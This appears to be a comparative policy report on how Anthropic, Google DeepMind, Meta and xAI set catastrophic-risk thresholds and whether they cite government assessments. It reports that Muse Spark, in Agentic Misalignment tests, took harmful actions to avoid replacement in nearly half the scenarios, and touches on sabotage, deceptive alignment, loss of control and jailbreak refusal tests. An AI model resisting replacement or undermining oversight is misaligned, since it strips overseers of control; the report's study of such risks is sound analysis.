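An official assessment would have been most useful to Anthropic here. Two months earlier, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had published its study in which frontier models helped non-experts to plan the recovery of a virus, but Anthropic mentions only its own tests and the trial. Rival companies and legislators have more reason to believe a public body than to believe Anthropic. Citing the study would not have settled the matter, though, since Anthropic's doubts were about what people can do in a laboratory.

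For the sabotage threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers argue their systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. It accepts that this argument may at first rely heavily on what models cannot do. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, published in February, the same month as version 3.0, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose a loss-of-control risk. Anthropic could also have cited that judgment as good support for the argument at the time, though the citation would have needed replacing before long.

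### The threshold for new weapons

In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of the policy to "better track the threat model of concern", according to the policy's version history.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) set this threshold at models that could significantly help threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make and use weapons capable of damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the model to replace the scarce human expertise that Anthropic calls "currently the primary barrier" to developing such weapons. A well-resourced team could then use the model for everything from designing an agent to spreading it, without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise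 need. The harm now has to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse, which is a lower bar than before, but the requirement for the model is more specific.

Anthropic illustrates the threshold with examples in the footnotes. The team might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading international programmes, and the specialists might number in the hundreds. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Anthropic gives no source for these figures and cites no government risk assessment anywhere in the introduction or the thresholds.

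The claim about the primary barrier most needs a source, because the threshold depends on it. Expertise may well stop most groups, as many biosecurity specialists would say, but a group might instead fail because it can't produce enough of an agent, can't spread it, or is found by the police first. If production is the main obstacle, a model that replaces a world-leading designer adds less danger than Anthropic assumes. A weaker model that is good at solving production problems could add more danger without reaching the threshold. Past weapons programmes are the best evidence, and governments hold much of the record. Anthropic writes that it is concerned with teams that would be "realistic for real-world threat actors", but doesn't identify who judged what is realistic.

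### From a stated danger to a pass mark

The threshold for novices has the longest record. Anthropic called it CBRN-3 in 2025 and has limited it to chemical and biological weapons since 2026. The table sets out the threshold, from the danger it addresses to the pass mark used in testing. The definitions come from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and the account of testing comes from its 2026 post.

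| Step | Anthropic's choice | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | Many more people could cause this kind of damage, and defences might not improve to match | None |
| Attacker | Someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None |
| Resources | Funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start | None |
| Capabilities of concern | A confidential list | Unpublished |
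| Comparison | Full access to the model, against the online resources of 2023 | Anthropic's aim of measuring risk relative to 2023 |
| Tests | Quick tests of biological knowledge, and a laboratory trial | Anthropic, and a trial it supported but doesn't name |
| Pass mark | No score; Anthropic acts as if the model has crossed the threshold unless it can show otherwise | Anthropic's own rule |

Anthropic does not credit a government document at any step. Some steps may rely on a contractor's work, because the company says it used commissioned research, but it doesn't connect any report to a particular choice. Government influence is most likely in the confidential list. The list could be based on a government's list of dangerous agents, as part of OpenAI's Critical threshold is, or on advice from the institutes that Anthropic planned to share it with. Anthropic says only that it is "uncertain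 how to choose a specific threshold" and that it keeps the list up to date.

The fixed 2023 baseline is sensible because if Anthropic compared each model only with what was available the year before, every step might look small while the total risk kept growing. The comparison is hard to make in practice, as Anthropic admits, because a tester can't easily give one group of volunteers the internet as it was in 2023.

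Anthropic had to show that a model was unlikely to reach the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply the ASL-3 safeguards as though the model had reached it. It first activated those safeguards in May 2025. This rule errs on the side of caution when tests are inconclusive, but it relies on a judgement about how much doubt is acceptable, not a score, and Anthropic doesn't quantify the acceptable doubt. Anthropic also declined to set a pass mark for red-teaming, in which testers try to get dangerous help from the protected model. It said that an acceptable failure rate depends on how quickly the company can detect and fix a failure.

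In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic kept the description of an attacker with a basic technical background but left out the year of effort, the funding and the 2023 baseline. It also narrowed the threshold to weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Such details now belong in its risk reports.

### What a risk report has to contain

Under version 3.0, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. It covers all of the company's publicly available models, and any internal ones that could pose significant further risks. Each report has to document:

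- the criteria for deciding which catastrophic risks, or threat models, to assess
- the threat models themselves
- evidence about what each model can do and how it behaves
- the safeguards in place and how well they work
- anything else that matters to the analysis

Anthropic then has to estimate the risk that remains for each threat model after safeguards, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

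Anthropic does not have to name a source for its criteria or its threat models. A report could meet the requirement without a single reference by stating, for example, that Anthropic assesses any danger that might kill a very large number of people and that AI might make more likely. Every report must also include at least the four threat models already in the policy, so the criteria can only add to them. Any explanation for those four would be in the policy, where Anthropic cites no official assessment.

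The older policy was more demanding on this point. In 2025 it required Anthropic to make a "compelling case" that the company had identified the "most likely and consequential" threat models and was not overlooking another that carried substantial risk. That case is hard to make without official evidence about who is attempting what.

Estimating the remaining risk requires the same evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model raises a novice's chance of making a weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If ten people try in a decade, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.02. If 1,000 try, it rises from one to two. Anthropic can, at least in principle, run experiments to investigate a novice's chance of success with and without the model, but it can't learn from testing its models how many people will try.

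System cards supplement the risk reports. When Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those covered in the last report, it has to discuss, in the system card or elsewhere, how the new model changes that report's analysis. The main argument about a threat model should therefore be in the report, and a system card that cites no official sources may simply be building on that argument.

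Outside reviewers comment publicly on the strength of a risk report's reasoning, so they could object when a threat model has no evidence behind it and ask for better sourcing. Anthropic must commission an external review when a report covers "highly capable" models, meaning those that reach the automated research threshold, and redacts information that matters to the conclusions. Since version 3.2, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that receives Anthropic's risk reports, can also request a review. A public body such as AISI would seem to qualify as a reviewer, since reviewers need experience in testing for dangerous capabilities, reasons to be candid and no financial interest in Anthropic.

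A report may also rest on official information that the public can't see, because Anthropic may redact material to comply with national security restrictions. If an agency gave the company classified evidence about a weapon, for example, the public report might omit it. The reviewers might not see it either, because Anthropic can withhold whatever the law prohibits it from sharing.

### Automated research and the first declared crossing

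Anthropic documents its sources best for a danger on which governments have published very little. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the gains from better methods. It estimated yearly growth between 2018 and 2024 from three factors:

- 4.2 times from more computing power
- 2.8 times from more efficient algorithms
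- 3 times from improvements made after training

Multiplying these gives growth of about 35 times a year. A model reached the threshold if AI progress in one year matched two years of growth at that rate, which is roughly 1,000 times (35 × 35).

Anthropic cites Epoch AI, a private research organisation, for the first two factors and calls the third an "informal estimate". If the third factor were 2 instead of 3, yearly growth would be about 24-fold and the threshold about 550, just over half of Anthropic's rounded figure. Readers can do this calculation only because Anthropic published its working, which it has not done for the biological thresholds.

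Anthropic's assessments became less certain as its models improved. In February 2026 the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. But it warned in the system cards for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that crossing the threshold was becoming hard to rule out, and that its assessments were "more subjective than we would like". It therefore began to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models without waiting for one to cross the threshold.

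Version 3.0 reduced the two research thresholds to one, which Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 after readers found the wording ambiguous. The threshold is now met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates to double the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, for reasons that plausibly include automation. By version 3.4, Anthropic had tightened the second condition by requiring that progress also be double the fastest sustained rate it has observed without such help, over at least three generations of models. Only Anthropic can measure most of this, so a government assessment could do little to set the baseline.

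The outside check on this threshold has come from METR, a private organization. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR examined a private version of the August report and other unpublished data. It agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR isn't a complete outsider, since it proposed the kind of policy that Anthropic adopted, but it disagreed with Anthropic publicly even though Anthropic had the right to redact the review.

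Five days later Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its policy. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article, quotes the stock-market filing that announced this. In the quoted passage, Anthropic bases the decision on its own forecast of later models and of its "overall rate of progress", and not on results it had already seen from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the announcement, Anthropic had written that this model did not meet the threshold, although it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to count progress it expects as well as progress it has seen.

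### Where Anthropic puts its legal duties

Anthropic deals with laws such as SB 53, which defines catastrophic risk with specific figures, in compliance documents separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. The main one is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic links to SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU code of practice. This separation partly explains the lack of official sources in the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the policy alone does not show that governments have little say in how Anthropic manages risk.

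A compliance document almost has to cite laws, so counting the official references in one of Anthropic's would not settle whether the company relies on government assessments of danger. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, uses figures from legislation to set a severity threshold for harm. Those figures don't help a developer estimate how likely a harm is, or work out which test would reveal that a model makes the harm easier to cause.

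## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and Gemini reports

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. It published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, becoming the third frontier developer to adopt such a policy, according to the newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. Version 3.1, from April 2026, appears to be the latest, since it is listed first in Google DeepMind's *Our approach to safety*. No version cites a government risk assessment. All four cite the same British government guidance document, so Google DeepMind's official sources have changed less than Anthropic's.

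Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Version 3.1 of the framework has five: one each for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and two for AI systems that speed up or take over AI research. It also has two lower "tracked" levels, for dangers that are significant but not severe.

| Version | Government documents cited | Government input mentioned | Use of RAND's security levels |
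|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (17 May 2024) | UK "Emerging processes" | None | Google DeepMind's own scale, with approximate RAND equivalents |
| 2.0 (4 February 2025) | UK "Emerging processes"; a UK AI Safety Institute template | UK AI Safety Institute thanked for input | A RAND level for each misuse threshold |
| 3.0 (22 September 2025) | UK "Emerging processes" | Governments, "where appropriate" | A level aligned with RAND's for each threshold except misalignment |
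| 3.1 (17 April 2026) | UK "Emerging processes" | Governments, "where appropriate" | The same, with an added level "2+" |

### The British document in the first footnote

The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* on 27 October 2023, days before the Bletchley summit. It had asked AI companies to publish their safety policies and wrote this companion to help readers compare them. The document describes nine processes, including testing models, securing their weights, labelling AI-generated content and auditing training data. Leading companies had already committed to six of the nine that July. The government calls the list a "potential menu" and says readers should not treat it as mandatory policy.

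The process closest to a safety framework is "responsible capability scaling". A company following it assesses risks before developing or releasing a model, decides in advance how much risk it will accept, commits to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepares to pause if those safeguards aren't ready. The government also suggests setting lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a company acts before a model passes the main ones.

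In its advice on testing, the government lists capabilities to look for, such as exploiting software flaws, manipulating people, and helping with biological, chemical or radiological weapons, but it doesn't estimate how likely or severe the resulting harm would be. A company therefore couldn't tell from this advice which danger deserved the most attention. The government addressed that subject in *Capabilities and Risks from Frontier AI*, a discussion paper published the same month, which Google DeepMind doesn't cite.

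The footnote's position doesn't suggest much reliance on the British document either. In the overview of version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind writes that the framework "is informed by the broader conversation" about such policies. The footnote to that sentence links to the British document, METR, OpenAI, the Frontier Model Forum and two Anthropic pages, one of them about complying with California's SB 53. Google DeepMind doesn't specify what it took from any of them, and it never mentions the British document when discussing a threshold, a test or a safeguard.

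The link was closer in 2024. Version 1.0 used the British name, "Responsible Capability Scaling", in the footnoted sentence. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that the framework "follows" this approach. Version 1.0 listed four core components: identifying dangerous capability levels, testing for them, planning safeguards in advance, and involving outsiders where appropriate. All four have counterparts in the British document. Google DeepMind has since dropped the name but kept the components.

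The British government probably supplied the name "responsible capability scaling", while METR and the companies probably supplied most of the substance. The guidance came out almost seven months before version 1.0, so it could have influenced the framework. But METR's proposal and Anthropic's first policy, which Google DeepMind cites in the same footnote, came out about a month before the guidance. The government explains that it was collecting practices that companies already used or that researchers were discussing. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind thanks METR for its expertise on responsible capability scaling but thanks no government body. The framework's "early warning" tests, which resemble the buffer thresholds, build on research that Google DeepMind described in May 2023.

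This is a passing citation, which is clearer in the later versions because Google DeepMind has moved away from parts of the guidance without changing the footnote. In version 1.0, it said it would put further deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if safeguards weren't ready in time. In version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold, and versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention putting development on hold. The British guidance also suggests telling the authorities whenever a model reaches a risk threshold, but Google DeepMind aims to tell them only if the model poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety".

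### A government template that came and went

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) cites a second official source. The framework requires a safety case, an argument that others can assess for why the risk is acceptably low, before a model that has reached a critical level becomes generally available. A footnote to the definition points "for reference" to a template from the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), as the body was then called.

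AISI's template is for "inability" arguments, which try to show that a model isn't capable of causing a harm. The template is an odd fit for a model that has already reached a misuse threshold. It fits better with the same version's section on deceptive alignment, the risk that an AI system purposefully undermines human control. That section proposes two safety cases, one of which depends on showing that a model would be incapable of undermining control in this way.

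Google DeepMind also thanked AISI, METR and several research groups for their input on version 2.0. In version 3.0, it removed the acknowledgements and replaced the template with a paper by its own researchers. AISI's advice may well remain in the text, but nothing in the current version indicates this.

### Where the list of risks comes from

In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it decides which risks to cover by considering the characteristics of its models and other information, "such as our internal risk taxonomies, internal expertise and relevant external research". This is more detailed than version 3.0, where it said only that its choice rested on "early research". But outsiders can't consult the taxonomies or the experts, and "relevant external research" could mean anything from a blog post to the International AI Safety Report. Readers can't trace any of the risks to a particular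 source, or find out whether Google DeepMind considered an official assessment and disagreed with it.

The thresholds have also become harder to check. In version 2.0, a model reached the CBRN threshold if it could significantly assist a low-resourced actor with scientific protocols, substantially increasing that person's ability to cause a mass casualty event. It reached one of the cyber thresholds if it cut the resources needed for a high-impact attack tenfold, compared with using the AI tools of 2024. Since version 3.0, a model has reached the CBRN threshold if its help to people with modest resources would add "expected harm at severe scale" in certain "reference scenarios". Google DeepMind doesn't publish the reference scenarios in the framework, or say how many deaths or how much damage would count as severe, whereas OpenAI gives figures for both deaths and damage.

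Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability, so it depends partly on how many people attempt an attack, as does the remaining risk that Anthropic estimates. Official evidence is therefore more useful to Google DeepMind under the new wording than under the old, but the company still cites none.

### How Google DeepMind uses RAND

Google DeepMind refers much more exactly to a report on protecting model weights from theft by RAND, a private research organisation. RAND sorts attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and defines a security level for each. In version 1.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind used its own scale and noted the roughly equivalent levels from a RAND working paper. RAND published the full report later in the month that version 1.0 came out, and in version 2.0 Google DeepMind replaced its own scale with RAND's.

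Google DeepMind recommended RAND's security level 2 for the CBRN and cyber thresholds, level 3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI progress, and level 4 for one that automates AI research. In a footnote with page numbers, it explains that it adopts RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks, the concrete measures for each level. At level 3, for example, Google DeepMind aims for the kind of protection RAND describes but decides for itself which controls will provide it. It justifies this by quoting RAND's warning that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". In another footnote, it acknowledges that RAND didn't design the levels with automated AI research in mind, and says it uses them there as the most useful reference available.

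The RAND citation is operative because readers outside Google need RAND's report to understand what "security level 3" means. Google DeepMind also changed its own scheme after the report came out. No version of the framework gives a government document comparable treatment.

RAND defines the security levels, but Google DeepMind chooses which level each threshold needs, partly by weighing protection against "costs to innovation". In version 3.1, it raised the CBRN, cyber and manipulation thresholds from level 2 to a new level, 2+, to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals or other non-state groups. RAND puts roughly these attackers in its third class. Google DeepMind still argues, in nearly the same words as version 3.0, that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons are unlikely to pose a theft threat of that class. The two positions are compatible, because a criminal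 group could steal the model and leak it to others.

Google DeepMind cites no security agency to explain why it raised the level, although these agencies are an obvious source of evidence about who steals valuable software. Version 3.1 was also the only version it published without a press release, which might have explained the change.

### The manipulation threshold

In version 3.0 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially" change people's beliefs and behavior in certain high-stakes contexts by interacting with them, and if severe additional harm could reasonably result. Google DeepMind describes the threshold as exploratory and the research as "nascent". It cites no government assessment of influence operations, or any other source, for the threshold in version 3.0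 or 3.1.

One such assessment is the declassified report that US intelligence agencies published in March 2021 on foreign attempts to influence the 2020 federal elections. It could have helped Google DeepMind identify the contexts that attackers care about, though it could not have shown how persuasive a chatbot is in conversation. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers manipulation by AI, was also public two months before version 3.1.

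Government experience is also relevant to the recommended security level. Google DeepMind argues against expensive protection for these models on the grounds that the harm would develop slowly and that society can defend itself. It offers no evidence in the framework for these claims about how real populations respond to manipulation.

The British document in the first footnote names manipulation as a capability to test for, but Google DeepMind cited it in two earlier versions that had no manipulation threshold. Regulation is a likelier influence, as it was for OpenAI. The EU code came out in July 2025, two months before version 3.0. In one passage of that version, Google DeepMind refers to managing "systemic risk", the term used in EU law. The same passage in version 3.1 has "significant and severe risk" instead.

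### The Gemini reports

Google publishes a short model card with each major Gemini model and gives more detail in a separate safety report. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), Google DeepMind applied version 3.0 of the framework and explained what it had based its threat models on.

| Risk | Basis of the threat model | Government source named |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Public literature, case studies, expert surveys, internal judgement | None |
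| Cyberattacks | More than ten major attacks from the past 15 years, with experts' cost estimates | None |
| Harmful manipulation | A 2024 paper on persuasive AI, internal judgement | None |
| Automated AI research | Internal research | None |
| Misalignment | A 2025 paper on stealth and situational awareness | None |

The work on cyberattacks is the most detailed. Google DeepMind divided each past attack into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. One or two specialists estimated the cost of each phase, and Google DeepMind then estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. In a hypothetical attack that cost $1 million, including $400,000 for reconnaissance, using AI to do half of the reconnaissance would make the attack 20% cheaper.

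The cases include espionage by states and attacks on critical infrastructure. Much of the public evidence about such attacks comes from government investigations, so official findings may have entered the model without a citation. Those findings would concern past attacks, while the National Cyber Security Centre's forecasts are about how attackers will use AI, which an estimate of costs can't show.

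For manipulation, Google DeepMind distinguished process harms, such as bypassing a person's rational judgement, from outcome harms, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. It focused on outcome harms in the high-risk areas that its internal experts judged "least remote". The paper behind this distinction and the papers Google DeepMind cites for cyberattacks and misalignment all have lead authors whom the company credits as contributors to the framework. The sources a reader can look up are therefore largely the company's own, though that doesn't make the research wrong.

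The move to expected harm affected how Google DeepMind classified Gemini 3 Pro. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, had reached the alert threshold for CBRN, which is set below the critical level to give early warning. For a time, Google DeepMind couldn't rule out that the model had also reached the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro did better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about as well on another that tests virology troubleshooting, but it didn't reach the alert threshold under version 3.0 of the framework, which Google DeepMind describes as "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

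The company had some grounds for this. Specialists who tried to extract dangerous help found that the model mostly saved time and left out details that a poorly resourced attacker would need. Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, in which novices worked with AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, or with the internet alone. It kept its CBRN safeguards as a precaution. But it admits that its estimates of harm are "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. Outsiders also can't see the scenarios behind these estimates, though they could at least have compared the new calibration with an outside judgement if the company had cited an official assessment of who attempts such attacks.

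Google DeepMind doesn't name the outside groups that tested Gemini 3 Pro for CBRN risks, and thezvi complained that he couldn't tell whether they included government institutes.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026 and gave it first to selected cybersecurity defenders while taking part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Google DeepMind's 217-page *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on CBRN threat modelling, which is the natural place to cite an official source on that danger. thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* points out that Google, in its summary of its assessment, can't rule out that the model has reached several thresholds. The threat models therefore matter more for Argon, because the company has to rely more on its view of who might misuse the model and what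 obstacles they face.

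## Meta's and xAI's frameworks and model reports

Meta starts with the catastrophes it wants to prevent and uses them to determine how to test its models. xAI instead sets limits on how its models may score on particular tests. Meta's current framework cites no government document, but a list kept by two US agencies influences one of the tests Meta uses to decide whether a model is safe to release.

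### Two versions of Meta's framework

Meta (2025) published version 1.1 of its *Frontier AI Framework* on 3 February 2025. The introduction links the framework to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made in May 2024 at a summit hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. The companies promised to publish such frameworks, which explains why Meta wrote one but not why it set its thresholds where it did. Meta also wrote that "engagements with governments" informed its threat modelling, as did outside experts and the wider AI community.

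Version 2, Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, keeps the sentence about governments from version 1 but drops the commitments. In a footnote on its expert workshops, Meta says that for certain catastrophic risks the work "will necessarily include working with government officials", who have the specific knowledge needed. Most developers don't state their dependence on governments this strongly, but Meta doesn't say which risks it means or whether any officials have attended.

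Version 2's only full addition to the list of risks is loss of control, a smaller change than the new title suggests. Both versions cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which Meta had already called the most urgent risks in 2025. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), the post announcing version 2, presents loss of control as a new section and names no government source for it. In the framework, Meta bases the section on its own research, which found that many routes to losing control involve the failure of the same few safeguards. The section focuses on two of these safeguards, the ability to understand a model before deployment and to oversee it afterwards.

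Meta knew of an official assessment it could have cited, since it was an industry reviewer of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. That report would have been an awkward source, because it concluded that current systems could not yet pose this risk. The AI Security Institute's (AISI's) work on self-replication is more relevant. Meta leaves self-replication out of its thresholds and lists it among outcomes for which existing tests are "too nascent". By then, AISI had reported that models' success on its self-replication tests had risen steeply. Meta could reasonably answer that copying files in a test environment falls well short of escaping a company's control, but it doesn't discuss the tests.

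Meta also lists nuclear and radiological weapons as an emerging risk without a threshold. Like OpenAI, it argues, without citing anyone, that materials are a bigger obstacle to nuclear weapons than expert information. Meta's footnote about government officials probably applies to this risk, if it applies to any.

### Working back from a catastrophe

Meta's method has four steps. The company first names a catastrophic outcome, such as the spread of known biological weapons to people with little skill. It then runs exercises with its own experts and, "where appropriate", outside ones, to work out threat scenarios that could lead to that outcome. For each scenario, it identifies the abilities a model would need in order to help. Finally, it tests whether the model has them.

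Meta uses four criteria to decide whether to include an outcome. OpenAI partly based its own five criteria on them, and the two lists are nearly the same, except that Meta doesn't list measurability separately. Each criterion requires a judgement about the world outside the company. To decide that something is impossible with existing tools, for example, Meta has to know what criminals and hostile states can already do.

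Between the two versions, Meta changed how much a model must contribute to a scenario to reach a threshold. In 2025, a model reached the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario, meaning the scenario would not occur without that model. Since 2026, the main standard has been whether the model could "substantially contribute", which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. More models will meet the new standard. Meta also softened its response to a model reaching a threshold, changing the label on the critical threshold from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" and the label on the high threshold from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

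The new wording makes outside evidence more useful. Suppose a group needs a recipe, a laboratory and a way to spread an agent, and a model saves it three months on the recipe. The old standard wouldn't count this help if the group could have found the recipe elsewhere, but the new one does if the three months are material. That depends on whether such groups usually fail for lack of a recipe or a laboratory. Police and intelligence agencies have evidence about this. Meta may hear some of it when it talks to governments, but it doesn't attribute any scenario to them.

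### Where the scam scenario came from

Meta's scenario for online fraud has the best-documented source. In 2025, Meta described a model that automates whole scams for much less than the same services cost on the black market. Its example was "pig butchering", in which a fraudster builds a relationship with a victim over weeks before proposing a fake investment. Meta kept the scenario in version 2, broadened it to include extortion, and compared the cost with what is feasible without frontier AI. In neither description does Meta give a source for current prices or a figure for the "significant financial loss" that would make a wave of scams catastrophic.

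Official figures were available from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which publishes the losses that victims report each year. Those losses came to $16.6 billion in 2024. A developer could use that total as a baseline and say, for instance, that doubling it would be catastrophic. The figures can't show how much AI would increase losses, but they would give readers some idea of the scale Meta has in mind.

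Meta names its source when it applies the scenario to a model. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, says that Meta hired the company Charlemagne Labs to analyse the economics of the main kinds of scam. The company found that AI could help criminals most with tasks other than talking to victims, such as hacking and gathering information about targets. It also built a persuasion test of 852 scenarios, in which one model tries to talk a sceptical simulated victim into an action such as clicking a link. Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above Kimi K2.5, the best of the four open models compared, which scored 54.0.

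Meta relied on the Charlemagne Labs analysis to conclude that this small lead would not change the economics of fraud enough to make the model high-risk. The citation is operative because without it readers would not know why a higher score at manipulating people was acceptable. But the source is a private contractor. It influenced how Meta judged the model, but probably not the choice of scams as a danger, because Meta had written that scenario more than a year before this report.

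### How Muse Spark came to be high-risk

The report's most serious finding concerned biology and chemistry. Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to an attack, so it classified the unprotected model as high-risk. It released the model after adding safeguards that it judged sufficient to reduce the risk to "moderate or lower".

The finding rests partly on tests of what Meta calls bottlenecks, the tasks that would otherwise stop an attacker. Meta developed the tests with Faculty, a British AI company, and other consultants. They chose tasks based on how important each was to overcoming the obstacle, how much AI could help, whether existing models could already do it, how many kinds of attack required it, and whether they could build a test in the time available. Experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. Meta called an answer "possibly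 enabling" at 50% of the available points and "likely enabling" at 70%.

| Type of task | Tasks | Muse Spark at 50% or more | Best open model at 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 15 | 10 | 8 |
| Biological threats | 16 | 8 | 9 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 13 | 12 | 12 |

Meta openly acknowledges that these cut-offs are uncertain. Its experts disagreed about how to design the tasks, how to mark them, and what score would matter in the real world. They disagreed so much about which mistakes would ruin an attack that Meta left those "critical failures" out of the published results. The 50% and 70% cut-offs are therefore conventions, and Meta doesn't trace them to evidence about past attacks.

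The published total also counts every task equally, although Muse Spark did better at some stages than others. It reached 50% on both tasks about acquiring a biological agent, but on only four of the 11 about producing one. The model is less dangerous than eight out of 16 suggests if most groups fail at production, but more dangerous if most fail earlier because they can't obtain the agent.

Some of Meta's consultants may have brought government knowledge to the work. Meta says they have decades of experience in biodefence and names Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. Deloitte and Faculty have government clients. Indirect government influence is therefore likely, though outsiders could not identify a task that came from it.

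Government testers had a clearer effect on one biological test, SeqQA, which asks questions about analysing DNA sequences. Meta gave the model software tools and removed the option to decline a question, to replicate tests that the British and American AI safety institutes had run in 2024. The citation explains why Meta allowed models to decline questions in a companion test but not in this one. Meta drew on the institutes' work for its test method, not for an assessment of the danger. Similarly, Meta reports its results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, separately from its other hacking tests, partly because both institutes use it.

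Meta has since published two more reports on the Muse Spark family. The *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* covers the same three risk areas. The *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* repeats only the tests most relevant to that version of the model, so a source missing from it may still be the basis for a test in the original report.

### A federal list inside a refusal test

Meta's documents draw on their most consequential official source indirectly, through a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions used to compare models. The benchmark, SecureBio's BioTIER, measures how often a model refuses dangerous biological requests. One example Meta gives of its conditions for releasing a model above the "moderate or lower" level is that the model must refuse or safely answer at least 80% of BioTIER's prompts, and at least 40% when testers use standard tricks to get round the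 safeguards. Meta links to SecureBio in the framework but mentions no government body there.

The link to government appears in the model report, where Meta describes BioTIER's 501 prompts. One of the three categories covers pathogens and toxins on the US select agent list, which is probably also the list OpenAI means by "regulated" threats. The second is "dual use research of concern", a term from US government policy on risky biological research. The third covers knowledge that could directly help someone create or release a pandemic agent.

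Federal regulators have therefore helped decide which requests a Meta model must refuse, although they wrote the select agent list to determine which laboratories must register and secure their stocks. The list includes animal and plant diseases, such as foot-and-mouth disease, which would devastate farms but hardly affects people. Meta adopts the list's emphasis on agricultural diseases when it uses BioTIER to judge catastrophic risk.

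The 80% refusal limit does not come from an official source. A model can answer 100 of the 501 prompts and still pass. If Meta looks only at the total and the pandemic category has 100 prompts or fewer, a model could in theory answer every pandemic prompt and still meet the limit. Inside Meta's chatbot, Muse Spark refused 98% of the prompts, which leaves about ten, and its refusal rate stayed far above 40% under each of five standard attacks. Among the rival models that Meta tested, Claude Opus 4.6 would have passed, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro would not.

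Meta sets numerical limits for other risks too, and these have much weaker links to official sources.

| Test | Meta's limit | Muse Spark | Author | Basis of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTIER | At least 80% refused or answered safely | 98.0% | SecureBio | Select agents, risky research, pandemic agents |
| Simple hacking challenges, such as Cybench | 75% in any category, within ten attempts, leads to harder tests | 79.0% overall on Cybench | University researchers (Cybench) | Past hacking competitions |
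| MASK | At least 40% | 89.1% | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Pressure to lie |
| Agentic Misalignment | At most 50% | 47.7% | Anthropic | Invented workplace conflicts |

In the Agentic Misalignment scenarios, a model can take harmful actions to avoid being replaced or to pursue its goal. Muse Spark did so in nearly half of them, just under Meta's limit of 50%, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Muse Spark would have failed if the limit had been 45%, and Meta, which calls the limit illustrative, doesn't explain why it chose 50%.

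### xAI's limits on benchmark scores

xAI released a draft of its Risk Management Framework in February 2025 and a full version on 20 August 2025. Later versions may differ. The August version deals with malicious use, mainly involving biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and with loss of control. It contains two numerical conditions for deploying a model. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted queries, such as requests for help with a biological weapon, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

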